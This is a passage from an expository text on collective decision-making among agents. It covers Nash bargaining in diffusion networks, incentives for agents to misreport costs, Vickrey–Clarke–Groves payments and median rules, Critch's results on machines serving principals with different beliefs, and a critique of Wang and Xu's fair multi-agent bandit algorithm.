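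Agents in a network can use Nash bargaining without exchanging extra messages. Each agent replaces its cost with −ln(d_k − J_k(w)), which it can calculate alone, and the agents run the usual diffusion strategy. They must start at a decision w where J_k(w) < d_k for every agent, because the logarithm is undefined otherwise. Unequal influence in the network still shifts the result. If agent 1 has three times agent 2's influence, w falls from 1.09 to 0.72.

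Nash bargaining can also reach decisions that no weighted sum selects. In the bell-shaped example, suppose each agent would have a cost of 1 without agreement, the level that both costs approach far from their minimisers. The gains are exp(−(w − 1)²) and exp(−(w + 1)²), and their product, exp(−2w² − 2), is largest at w = 0. The implied weights are equal, but w = 0 is a local maximum of the equally weighted sum of costs. Nash's theory also allows lotteries, and a coin toss between w = −1 and w = 1 would give each agent an expected gain of 0.509 instead of 0.368.

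### Agents that misreport

All these rules assume that agents report their costs honestly and average their estimates as agreed. Under a weighted sum, an agent gains by overstating its cost. In the running example, w moved from 2 to 3.64 when agent 2 reported ten times its true cost.

An agent can also gain influence by copying its neighbours less. Suppose the two agents agree to give each other's estimates a share of 0.1, and agent 1 secretly cuts its share to 0.01. Its influence becomes ten times agent 2's, and for small step-sizes the network settles near w = 0.36. Agent 2 cannot easily detect this, because agent 1's estimates would also stay close to 0 if its cost were steeper. If agent 2 also cuts its share to 0.01, their influence is equal again. But at a step-size of 0.01, agents with such small shares settle too far apart to have a common decision.

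Under Nash bargaining, agents gain nothing by multiplying their costs, but they can gain by lying about what they would get without an agreement. Critch (2017) points out this incentive in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. If agent 1's true d_1 is 4 but it claims 2, its cost falls from 1.19 to 0.62, as the table shows. If agent 2 also lies and claims 6 instead of 16, agent 1 appears to need w below 1.41 and agent 2 above 1.55, so negotiations fail, although both would gain from any decision between 0 and 2.

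Payments can make honest reporting optimal for each agent when the network minimises an equally weighted sum of reported costs. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each agent pays the other agents' reported costs at the chosen decision, less an amount that its own report cannot affect. Leaving that amount aside, agent 2 bears its own cost plus agent 1's reported cost, which is the sum the network minimises if agent 2 is honest. At w = 2 this total is 4 + 4 = 8. If agent 2 reports ten times its cost, its own cost falls to 0.13 but its payment rises to 13.22.

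This works only if the agents can measure their costs in money, and someone outside the group may have to keep the payments. Someone must also see the reported costs, which agents in a diffusion network never exchange. The payments do not stop an agent from changing its averaging shares.

No payments are needed if the decision is a single number and each agent's cost rises with distance from its preferred value. The agents can take the median of their reported preferences and a default fixed in advance. With reports of 0 and 4 and a default of 2, the result is 2. Agent 1 gains nothing by reporting −100, because the median stays at 2, and a report above 2 would only move the result further from 0. With two agents, the median lies between the two reports, so it is also Pareto optimal. The method works for the bell-shaped costs too, but it does not extend easily to models with many parameters,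 and whoever sets the default largely determines the outcome.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no procedure can guarantee all of honest reports, voluntary participation and efficient trade without an outside subsidy. Critch leaves open the problem of getting honest reports when a machine serves several people.

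### Agents with different beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) note another gap in Harsanyi's argument, which is that it assumes all members agree on the probabilities. Critch studies what happens when they disagree. Two players with different beliefs and utilities build a machine that observes the world and acts for both of them. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their own beliefs as a result.

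Critch proves that the machine's policy is Pareto optimal only if it evaluates each player's utility with that player's own beliefs and shifts its priorities as evidence arrives. After a series of observations, player k's priority is proportional to

(k's starting weight) × (the probability that k gave to those observations).

The player who predicted the observations better therefore has more influence over the machine's goals. If the players have the same beliefs, the second factor is equal for both and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

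In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to look red to the robot's sensors and 10% likely to look green, and Bob thinks the reverse. With equal starting weights, Alice's priority is 0.9 if the cake looks red, so the robot gives her all of it. If it looks green, Bob gets all of it. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

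A robot with fixed priorities cannot match this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake and each player gets 20. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob gets everything, and if it is above 2/3, Alice does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to one player, but at least one player still expects at most 20.

If the robot makes three independent observations of this kind and all are red, Alice's priority is 9³ = 729 times Bob's. A player who turns out to be wrong can therefore lose almost all influence over later decisions.

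It is doubtful whether the group should accept this bargain. Each player expects 27 only because each is confident the other is wrong. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect only 15, less than the 20 from sharing. The bargain yields a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing yields 40. Mongin and Pivato call such agreement spurious unanimity, because the players support the same plan for incompatible reasons. They also explain that if two members differ in both beliefs and utilities but rank at least one pair of options the same way, no group ranking can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. Critch keeps the Pareto condition and gives up fixed priorities.

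Gilboa and colleagues instead apply the Pareto condition only to options where the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its belief is a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the robot would give red a probability of 50% and split the cake.

Averaging beliefs can also go wrong. In an example by Mongin and Pivato, one of three states is true. One member has evidence that rules out the third state, and the other has evidence that rules out the first. Together they could conclude that the second is true, but each gives it a probability of only 4%, so the average is also 4%. Agents should therefore share their evidence before averaging their beliefs or betting on them.

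### Fairness in multi-agent bandits

Learners may also have to discover how good each decision is while they try to be fair. Wang and Xu (2026) study this problem in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Here each reward is a list of numbers, and each learner has its own weights for combining them into a single utility. Rewards for the same arm also differ between learners, who can exchange estimates only over links that randomly work or fail.

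Their measure of fairness is Nash social welfare, the product of the agents' expected utilities. This is the Nash bargaining rule when every agent gets zero utility without an agreement. Because the agents choose a probability for each arm, the rule addresses Diamond's objection. If one arm gives utilities of (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), choosing either arm with certainty gives a product of 0, while choosing each with probability 1/2 gives 1/4.

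In Wang and Xu's algorithm, each agent uses its neighbours' weights to calculate what its reward would have been worth to them. It then averages its estimates with theirs and chooses probabilities that give a high product, with a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. Wang and Xu compare this with a second algorithm that only looks for Pareto-optimal arms and picks one of them at random. Their bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best possible result over T rounds, grows like T^(3/4) for the fair algorithm and like √T for the other. At these rates, ignoring constants, cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds with the fair algorithm and 100 times as many with the other.

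Wang and Xu attribute the difference to fairness, because agents with different rewards cannot simply pool their observations. The evidence for this is weak. The two bounds measure different shortfalls, and neither rules out a faster fair algorithm. The argument for the √T rate also appears to contain an error. It requires the uncertainty in each estimate to fall below half the gap between a good arm and a bad one. That gap is at most 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their formula for the uncertainty includes a constant greater than 1 that never shrinks.

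In simulations with four agents, five arms and 1,500 rounds, the fair algorithm had usually converged by the end. Versions in which agents did not share estimates, or did not calculate the value of rewards to their neighbours, kept falling further behind at a roughly constant rate. The algorithm relies on agents to report their true weights, and Wang and Xu do not consider agents that misreport them.
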